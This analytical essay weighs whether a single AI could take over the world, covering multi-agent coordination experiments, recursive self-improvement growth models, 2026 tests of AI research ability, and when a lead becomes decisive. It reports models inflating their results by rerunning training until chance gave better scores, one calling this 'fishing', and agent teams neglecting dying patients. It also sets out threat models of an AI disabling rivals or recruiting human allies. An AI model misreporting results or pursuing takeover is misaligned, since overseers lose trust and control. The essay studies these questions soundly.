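*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides some direct evidence from tests of AI agents in 77 scenarios where several people had to share something scarce. In one arrangement, a single agent served everyone. In another, each person had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The table shows average results for two Claude models as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

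| What people shared | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Time to get software fixes into a release | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Time to get software fixes into a release | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

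In a fourth setting, group bookings and food orders, the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

The teams failed in several ways. When agents shared a computing budget, many did nothing at all. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, the user's request had almost always been sent to the agent that made the booking, but that agent had the message in view only about half to two-thirds of the time when it committed. More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams that coordinated only through the calendar and shared patient notes succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for teams that could send messages.

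Paliskara and colleagues closed the gap by giving the clinic teams simple instructions: book every urgent patient for the same day, act on information from any caller, and finish booking before ending the call. The Opus 5 teams' success rate rose to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. This doesn't prove that teams are better, since the single agent might have improved with similar instructions, but it suggests that much of its advantage came from faults in how the teams worked, which their designers could correct.

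The experiment also gave the single agent every user's request, which is the condition Hayek said no planner could meet. In the clinic, when each patient gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's team scored 93% and the single agent scored 97%. When the facts came in over several calls, the team's score fell to 57%, while the single agent's fell only to 93%. The single agent was better at combining scattered facts once it had them all, but a world planner's difficulty is in getting them.

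### Teams with a shared goal

The agents in those teams worked for different people, so some conflict was natural. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) removed that cause by giving nine agents the same model and a common task. A manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, and the researchers compared the team's output with a single agent's.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Since 28 patients had sepsis, even a perfect program would have had to treat 27, which would have brought the average across all 100 patients to $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the two targets.

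With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's performance as a team on one task is evidently a poor guide to its performance as a team on another, and the gap showed no clear trend with more capable models.

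Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams often tested their own part of the program and never ran the whole. If they noticed that it would miss dying patients, they were more likely than a single agent to ignore this or treat it as another agent's job. Across the five models, the single agent's safety score was on average 24 points higher than the team's. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

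Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was similar to what a sensible human organisation would do: put one agent in charge of safety, with power to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

The teams were not necessarily less capable, because missing more sepsis cases also saved money. The experiment undermines the idea that agents with no private interests will automatically act for the good of the whole, since teams of these agents neglected the patients even though none of the agents stood to gain from it.

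### Ten thousand copies of one model

The largest publicly described group of AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once, all on the same internal model. They finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

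To count as one agent for premise 3, the copies should pursue a common goal, pool what they know and have some way to settle disagreements. The agents had a common goal, though it came from OpenAI, which also told separate groups to try to prove and to disprove that fluid motion always stays smooth. They pooled their knowledge only in part, since they could send messages only within their own group and wrote about 48,000 tokens on average for every message they sent. To spread ideas between groups, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights and put them into new prompts.

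People made the biggest decisions. About 100 agents had solved a related problem in roughly 50 hours, so OpenAI's staff moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes. They also replaced the model with a better-trained version during the run. All this looks more like a large research institute with very similar employees than like one mind. An institute can still be powerful, as an army can conquer a country without being one mind. But nobody has shown that 10,000 copies would stay organised for years on a goal of their own, without people to reassign them and settle their disputes.

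Being copies can even be a handicap. If forecasters' errors each have variance s² and any two forecasters' errors have correlation c, the error of their average has variance

s² × (c + (1 − c)/n)

where n is the number of forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 10,000 copies is about as accurate as the average of two forecasters whose errors are independent. Copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so adding more of them soon stops helping with this kind of error.

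Multiple planners can also interfere with one another by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between resources to complete up to eight jobs. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 5.12 jobs when every agent's prompt contained the same number, and 7.25 when each prompt contained a different number. With Gemini, the average rose from 5.50 to 7.25. The overall share of requests for each resource hardly changed, but the agents within each group spread out better. A third model, Haiku, made the same choice under every condition, so giving agents different numbers does not always solve the problem.

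A single planner can create variety on purpose. OpenAI encouraged its groups to try different approaches, and Bostrom suggests that a singleton might increase its own internal diversity if this served its goals. But a planner might not support ideas that looked wrong to it. The Navier–Stokes solution relied heavily on a strategy developed by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine describes their strategy as a radical departure from the methods most of their colleagues used. If a planner had assigned every mathematician to the approach that looked most promising, its 10,000 agents might have lacked the idea they needed.

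## How fast an AI could improve itself

The first three premises compare people with an AI at some fixed level of ability. Premise 4, that AI can improve itself fast, concerns how long it would stay at that level. Good described the mechanism, now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which better AI builds better AI. Models that write training software, run experiments and prepare data for their successors would be enough, even if no program rewrites its own code overnight.

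Bostrom's model of takeoff speed, effort divided by resistance to improvement, looks like this in his own terms:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

If a company doubles its effort while the work becomes twice as hard, progress continues at the old rate. But once the AI supplies most of the effort, optimization power grows with its ability. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the AI further, stays constant, ability grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. If it rises in proportion to ability, ability grows by only a fixed amount each year.

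The equation is hard to test because the only way to measure recalcitrance is to divide effort by progress afterwards. But it narrows the dispute to whether improvement gets harder fast enough to offset the extra effort.

### One machine or a whole economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated how such growth would happen, mostly on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one project, perhaps a small one, could go from unimpressive to far beyond everyone else within weeks or even hours. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. For weeks, each splitting atom had caused, on average, slightly less than one other atom to split, so the reaction could not sustain itself. When the builders raised that average to 1.0006, the reaction began doubling every two minutes. An AI might pass a similar threshold once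 each improvement led to more than one further improvement of the same size.

He also pointed to evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, yet only humans build cities. He inferred that a few modest changes in design can greatly increase what a mind can do.

Hanson replied that this would be unlike nearly all growth in the past. A firm that improves its own tools still buys most of what it needs from others, and its discoveries leak out. He expected ability to depend more on a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge than on a few deep insights, so that no single project could produce most of that knowledge. The world economy took roughly a thousand years to double in the farming era and takes about 15 years in the industrial era. Hanson thought machine intelligence might cut this to months or weeks, but he expected many firms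 to share the growth.

Developments since 2008 have supported Yudkowsky on some points and Hanson on others. A few general designs now handle translation, programming and mathematics, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But these systems learn from enormous quantities of human writing, they need billions of dollars' worth of chips, and several companies have built them at about the same time, which fits Hanson's view better. We can't infer from this what will happen once AI does most of the research. Premise 4 could be true under either view, but only Yudkowsky's would by itself leave one project far ahead of its rivals.

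### Doublings that get shorter or longer

Researchers now mostly use a model from the economics of growth that replaces "ability" with something easier to measure. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do. Better software raises A, for example by cutting the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. The model assumes that

growth rate of A = c × (research labour)^λ × A^(−β)

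where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β describes how quickly new improvements become harder to find as the software gets better. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so research labour is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

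Growth accelerates only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, the returns to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, each round adds too few researchers to make up for the problems getting harder.

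The table works through two cases with β = 1 and a first doubling that takes three months.

| | λ = 1.2 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.7 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.23 times |
| Second doubling | 2.6 months | 3.7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 26 days | 19 months |
| Time to ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) | 17 months | 7.6 years |
| Time to unlimited doublings | 23 months | never |

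In the first case the lengths shrink so fast that they add up to a finite total, 3/(1 − 0.87), or about 23 months. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model must break down by then. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill point out that the model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it predicts almost any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

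The starting speed matters as much as whether r exceeds 1, which people often treat as the line between an explosion and a slow takeoff. If r is 1.2 but software efficiency takes two years to double the first time, the model's limit is more than 15 years away. Suppose instead that full automation immediately makes research ten times faster, so that the first doubling takes nine days rather than three months. Even with r = 0.7, efficiency would then rise a thousandfold in about nine months, before the slowdown became severe. Premise 4 therefore doesn't strictly need r to exceed 1.

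The model includes the number of researchers but not how clever they are, which is another weakness. Ho and Whitfill write that infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent page, would arguably achieve little. If AI researchers get smarter as well as more numerous, the true returns could be higher than r suggests. But intelligence may grow much more slowly than efficiency, which would make the returns lower.

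### What the estimates of r are worth

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated in 2025 that r for AI software lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. After allowing for uncertainty about the starting speed and about how far software can improve, they gave a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

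Ho and Whitfill tried two methods. One compared the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, as a stand-in for research effort, with how fast software in each field had improved. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the ranges were very wide. Counting papers also misses ideas that cross from one field to another. Language models, for instance, use residual connections, a technique that draws heavily on work in computer vision.

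Their other method uses growth rates at OpenAI after late 2022. Spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85, while software efficiency improved at about 1.1, which means it roughly tripled every year. Ho and Whitfill gave computing a weight of about two-thirds in research effort, because companies spend about that share of their research money on it. With the remaining third for staff,

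r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is almost exactly on the threshold. The answer depends heavily on the figure for software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now puts it at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Tenfold would raise r to about 2.0, and the ends of the range would give 0.6 and 3.4. Published estimates of software progress differ even more, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, partly because companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train a model.

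On all these estimates, r could well be either above or below 1. They give good reason not to be certain that premise 4 is true or that it is false, but they are little help in deciding whether its probability is 40% or 70%.

### If the number of chips stays fixed

The calculations so far treat research labour as the only input, but AI research also needs chips for experiments. Barak and Edelman made an early version of this objection when they claimed that hardware limits what a system can gain from rewriting its own software. If computing has a weight of two-thirds, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips raises research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), and growth speeds up only if r/3 exceeds 1. For r values of 0.96 and 2.0, r/3 is 0.32 and 0.67, so growth would slow down in both cases.

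In that formula, enough researchers can still make up for any shortage of chips. Economists also use a formula in which they can't. With equal weights for researchers L and chips K, and both set to 1 at the start, it is

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the L term vanishes as the number of researchers grows, and effort approaches a ceiling of 2^(1/|ρ|). *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the example of ρ = −0.2, where an unlimited supply of extremely capable AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That would still be a very fast takeoff by most people's standards. But the ceiling changes greatly with small changes in ρ. It is 4 when ρ is −0.5 and about 1,000 when ρ is −0.1.

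Measuring ρ has proved difficult. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to do so with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, researchers and chips could replace each other fairly easily. When they accounted for the fact that frontier experiments must grow with the largest models, the two became complements, so more of one was of little use without the other. The same data can therefore support either side, depending on whether ideas that work in small models reliably work in huge ones.

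There is some evidence that improvements in AI software often depend on larger training runs. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared an older design, the LSTM, with a modern version of the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer matched the LSTM with about 6 times less computing power in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Some of what looks like steady invention therefore comes from a few old ideas that save more computing power as models grow, and this source of progress would end if training runs stopped growing. Other improvements came from better data, which may depend less on scale. The Epoch AI post argues that computing power is probably a strong bottleneck, but still gives a 15% chance that software efficiency could rise 100,000-fold in one year.

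In practice, the number of chips won't stay fixed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. It estimates that the total amount of thinking AI systems do is growing over 500 times faster than total human research effort, which rises by less than 5% a year. If AI thinking kept growing at that rate after AI matched human researchers, total research effort would multiply every year even if r were below 1.

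Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also describe feedback loops outside software, in which AI designs better chips or helps to build more chip factories. These loops could loosen the limit on computing power, but they are slower because a new chip takes months to manufacture and a new factory takes years to build. They therefore fit a takeoff lasting years better than one lasting weeks.

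### Waiting for experiments

A more intelligent researcher can choose better experiments, but that doesn't make the chosen experiment run faster. Luuk (2026) studied this in a simulation published in November in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Researchers in the simulation searched for improvements in a pool that also contained useless ideas, and every test took the same time. Luuk defined a researcher's intelligence, s, as the probability of picking the best available idea; otherwise, the researcher picked at random. If a share q of the ideas is useful, the chance of picking a useful one is s + (1 − s)q.

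Luuk mostly compared an ordinary researcher with s = 0.1 and a superintelligent one with s = 0.9. If half of the ideas are useful, their chances of success are 0.55 and 0.95, so superintelligence speeds up the search only 1.7 times. If 5% are useful, the chances are about 0.15 and 0.91, and the speed-up is over 6 times. With these values of s, the speed-up cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9 times.

In the full simulation, the superintelligent researcher finished an easy set of tasks 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary researcher, and 7.5 times as fast when three-quarters of the ideas in the pool were useless. The gap widened mainly because the ordinary researcher's time rose from about 22 steps to nearly 100, while the superintelligent researcher's rose from 12 to 13. Luuk concludes that a large advantage appears only on hard problems, where many tests are needed and slow tests slow down all the work.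 When each test took 100 times as long, as a physical experiment might, even a perfect researcher needed about 900 units of time instead of 9. Compulsory approvals also reduced the advantage, from 8.6 to 2.8 times in a digital setting, because they added the same delay for every researcher.

The ceiling of 9 results from Luuk's choice of 0.1 and 0.9 and is not a finding about AI. With 0.01 for the ordinary researcher, the ceiling would have been 90. The simulated researchers can't invent a faster test or combine earlier results, and neither becomes more intelligent during the search. Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model of real systems, and accepts that purely digital research can move much faster than laboratory work.

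AI research is somewhere in between. Small experiments take minutes, but training a frontier model takes weeks or months, and nobody can be sure how good the result is until the training is well advanced. If each generation needed two months of training, there could be at most six a year, however quickly the AI thought of improvements. A developer could avoid part of this delay by training an existing model further instead of starting again. Still, a takeoff in minutes or days, which Bostrom classes as fast, looks much less plausible than one lasting a year or two.

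### Work that people still do

The limit from unfinished automation is simple arithmetic. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 90% of a project's work 20 times faster, the whole project goes about 7 times faster. However fast the AI becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 10 times, because the remaining 10% of the work takes as long as before. With 99% automated, the limit is 100 times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes when AI takes over the last few tasks, so a takeoff could look slow until shortly before it becomes fast.

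Earlier takeoff models included this by dividing AI research and chip design into many tasks. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE forecast how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) is needed to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them. If automating all of them needed 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, going from 20% to full automation would take four years. In practice it would take less time, because each newly automated task speeds up work on the rest.

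The tasks that are hard for AI probably have features in common. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that AI can handle software projects about 20 times longer when the results are easy to check and little original thinking is needed. Managers can put some research into that form, for instance by writing automatic tests. This is harder for decisions such as which of two research programmes should get the next billion dollars.

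### Harder ideas

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues that improvements become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. In the best-known example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took roughly 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This example weakens premise 4 less than it seems to. An 18-fold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same four decades. By the growth-rate method, r for chips was therefore about 5, far above 1. A feedback loop can accelerate even as ideas become much harder to find, because r depends on how many times output doubles for each doubling of effort. Chips didn't produce such a loop because human researchers couldn't use the chips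 they designed to double their own numbers.

Thorstad's other point, which is harder to answer, is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the quantities engineers measure, since exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance. If A doubles ten times but the AI becomes only modestly better at forecasting or strategy, premise 4 would be true of software, but the improvement would do little to help the AI rule.

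Small-scale AI research shows diminishing returns quite clearly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI agent that spent about two days trying to speed up the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together improved the training time by 11%. Doubling the speed would take at least another five or six such batches of changes, even if each helped as much as the first. However, Andrej Karpathy, who ran the experiment, had not found these changes himself. In a public competition to train a model as good as GPT-2, mostly human contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, about five doublings of speed, in 77 steps over roughly two years.

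### AI as an AI researcher in 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments. The model under test decided what to try and what to conclude, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. The test had eight research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model, and each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions without AI advice, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

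The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. This weakens the argument from fixed computing power, because doubling the quality of the experiments has the same effect as doubling the chip time. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, the probability that better choice of experiments alone would be enough to sustain accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%.

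On a second measure from the same test, the models' final scores relative to the experts', regardless of how much computing the models used, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. So models are reaching the experts' results sooner, but their final results are not improving any faster than before. A company trying to build the best model yet cares about both. The test also used ready-made problems whose answers were quick to check.

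Without those advantages, models do worse. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 chip-hours each and asked them to invent a training method. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the two methods were compared after equal training time. Sol also seemed to have copied older techniques. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

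Both models then inflated their reported results by rerunning nearly identical training until random variation produced a better score, and one called this fishing in its notes. This is especially worrying for recursive self-improvement, because an AI that deceives its employer about which changes work could fill its successor with useless ones. Newer models that probably remembered the human method did better but still failed to match it. The evaluation covers only one invention, so a model might do better on another.

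Automated research on well-defined faults is further along. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten measurable kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, in other models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help them. The agents could see at once from a benchmark score whether a method had worked.

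Choosing what to work on has no such score. In Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), models had to predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 matched their preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, written by models that had read the literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the real work but not its concrete methods. Both tests use human choices as the standard, so a model would lose points for having better ideas than people. That doesn't explain the results on the 25 machine-learning problems in Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), where agents had 12 hours to design their own experiments and all five models fell short of the target.

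### Is the loop already running?

The companies have reported a good deal of automation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of another model's training from fairly vague instructions. Anthropic said in June that people made less than 10% of the decisions about the direction of work between major breakthroughs. It also said that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened.

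More automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in Google's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Google's internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This is more direct evidence about premise 4 than any benchmark, because it covers a whole laboratory rather than one chosen task. However, Google was reporting on itself, and whether the index shows steady progress depends on how Google built it.

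A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict it by calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next versions of Gemini. Kavukcuoglu has a commercial reason to sound impressive, but both statements could be true. Under the growth model, steady progress requires more research effort every year because the problems get harder. AI could be supplying much of that increase, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise slow down.

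The early stages of a takeoff would look the same if a tenth of the work still depended on people. A steady index in 2026 is therefore strong evidence that AI had not yet greatly accelerated research at Google, but only weak evidence about what will happen once none of the work depends on people. Progress that sped up while a company's staff and chips stayed the same would be much better evidence that r is above 1. Neither statement from Google describes such a speedup.

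## When a lead over rivals becomes decisive

Even a fast takeoff would not by itself put one AI in charge of the world, because rivals might go through it at almost the same time. Premise 5 is that the leader would get too far ahead for anyone to stop it. Bostrom's case for this, as Grace summarizes it, depends on how long the leading project's head start is and how long the takeoff lasts.

In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. With that lead, a takeoff lasting days would end before the second project's began. If takeoff lasted decades, many projects would be under way together. People mostly disagree about the cases in between, where the second project starts its takeoff before the first has finished. Bostrom thinks the first could still end up far superior, because progress accelerates and a lead of a few months then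 makes a much bigger difference.

If capability doubles every d months, a lead of L months is worth a factor of 2^(L/d):

| Lead | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2.5 times | 16 times | 4,096 times |

Rivals could probably make up for a 1.6-fold disadvantage by pooling their resources, but a 64-fold one would be much harder to overcome. Premise 5 therefore depends heavily on premise 4. What is doubling also matters, because an AI with a 64-fold lead in software efficiency may be only slightly cleverer than its rivals.

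Forecasts of takeoff length fall mostly in the disputed middle. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the AI Futures Model's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months, and its 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an 18-month takeoff, measured on a scale from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates so much that the second half of the scale takes only the last three months. If a rival follows exactly the same path six months behind, the gap is 6% of the scale at the start, but the rival is only 29% of the way up when the leader reaches the top.

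### When the length of the takeoff cancels out

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, reach a different conclusion about takeoff length. In their model, the first AI needs time A after its takeoff to prepare an attack that would permanently disable any undefended rival. The second AI starts its takeoff later by a lag L, and afterwards needs time D to prepare a defence. If both takeoffs last for time T, the first AI prevails when

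T + A < L + T + D

T appears on both sides and cancels, leaving A < L + D. With a lag of six months, an attack that takes one month to prepare succeeds even if the defence takes no time. An attack that takes two years to prepare succeeds only if the defence takes more than 18 months.

The cancellation results partly from assuming that A and D are fixed. A faster takeoff would probably shorten the attack, because the leader would become more capable than its rival while both were preparing. But the model shows that a large lead can be useless if it takes too long to exploit.

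Its results depend almost entirely on the assumed times. If one is fairly confident that the lag will be months and that attack and defence will take days, the probability that a single AI prevails is at least 92%. With an average lag of 15 days, an attack of 30 days and a defence of 3 days, it is about 0.3%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that attacks would be quicker than defences. Nobody has measured any of these times for an AI trying to disable its rivals.

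### A decisive lead in a slow takeoff

In a guest contribution to Grace's post, Christiano gave the usual reason for doubting premise 5, which is that new technologies normally spread and a small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

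That would make the team equivalent to about $10 trillion of ordinary spending. A company with a budget of $50 billion would need only a 200-fold rise to match that. If capability doubles every nine months, a 200-fold advantage requires a lead of nearly six years, but if it doubles every month, a lead of eight months is enough.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show that one project could dominate even without such rapid doubling. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

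He first claimed that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, could have beaten every army of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress takes only 0.3 to 3 years, and technology companies often have leads of that length. A company could keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries. It wouldn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined, because it could also use everything that others published. If the world publishes 90 useful ideas a year and the company finds 10 more and keeps them secret, the company has 100 new ideas while everyone else has 90.

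The comparison with 1910 is weaker than it sounds, because an army sent back in time would soon need fuel and spare parts that nobody could supply. A bigger problem is that no great power ever got 30 years ahead of the others. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks much more than a single company does.

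Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose rivals find 100 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 300, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times faster, rivals can find those 300 ideas in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a hoard of 3,000. Growing the hoard that much would be about as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

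If every project kept all its ideas secret, the lead in time would stay the same. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. The lead in time shrinks when most of the leader's progress comes from public ideas, because those speed up its rivals too. He concluded that the original argument was wrong, but still thought a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

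Rivals in a slow takeoff would also be stronger than today's institutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a takeoff model in which, under many assumptions, AI transforms much of the world before any system fully reaches human level. The leader would then compete with armies and companies that already used very capable AI.

On the other hand, small forces with modest leads have sometimes won. A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires. Others answered that the Spaniards had brought diseases to which they were immune, and that many discontented locals had joined them. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. This is a good reason not to measure the required lead only by economic size. But governments, unlike the Aztecs,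 have been hearing about this danger for years.

### What widens a lead and what narrows it

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considers what would happen if developers published all their code and discoveries. Everyone could then use the same algorithms, and projects would differ mainly in computing power and data. The race would be closer and a singleton less likely. The main exception is a world that already has more than enough chips and lacks only one final idea. In that case, openness would improve a small group's chance of finding the idea first.

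Chips are harder to copy than ideas. A thief can steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, but not the data centre. If the leader has ten times as many chips as the thief, it can still run about ten times as many copies of the same model. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind and has less computing power needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely, while a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

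The follower takes longer than six months because it relies on the leader for ideas. At first, 81% of its progress comes from copying, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. Copying alone would halve the gap every six and a half months but never close it. Gan fitted these figures to an imagined scenario, so they aren't measurements of any real company or country. They illustrate why a follower that relies on copying can stay behind for years and still prevent the leader from dominating.

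Revenue can widen a lead, since a company with the best model can earn more, buy more chips and train a better one. This takes time. If the leader's computing power triples each year and its rival's grows 2.5-fold, the ratio between them grows by 20% a year, or about 73% in three years. But selling a model also lets rivals study its answers and train their own systems on them. Grace thinks it will usually be obvious whether selling or hoarding is better. Her example is the inventor of writing, who probably should not have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power, even if that might have looked promising.

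A company can avoid part of this problem by using its best models only for its own research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses AI companies that have agreed to slow down but can't observe one another's internal models until later. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company that cheats can build before its rival responds. If its capability doubled every three months and the rival noticed nothing for six months, the hidden lead would be fourfold.

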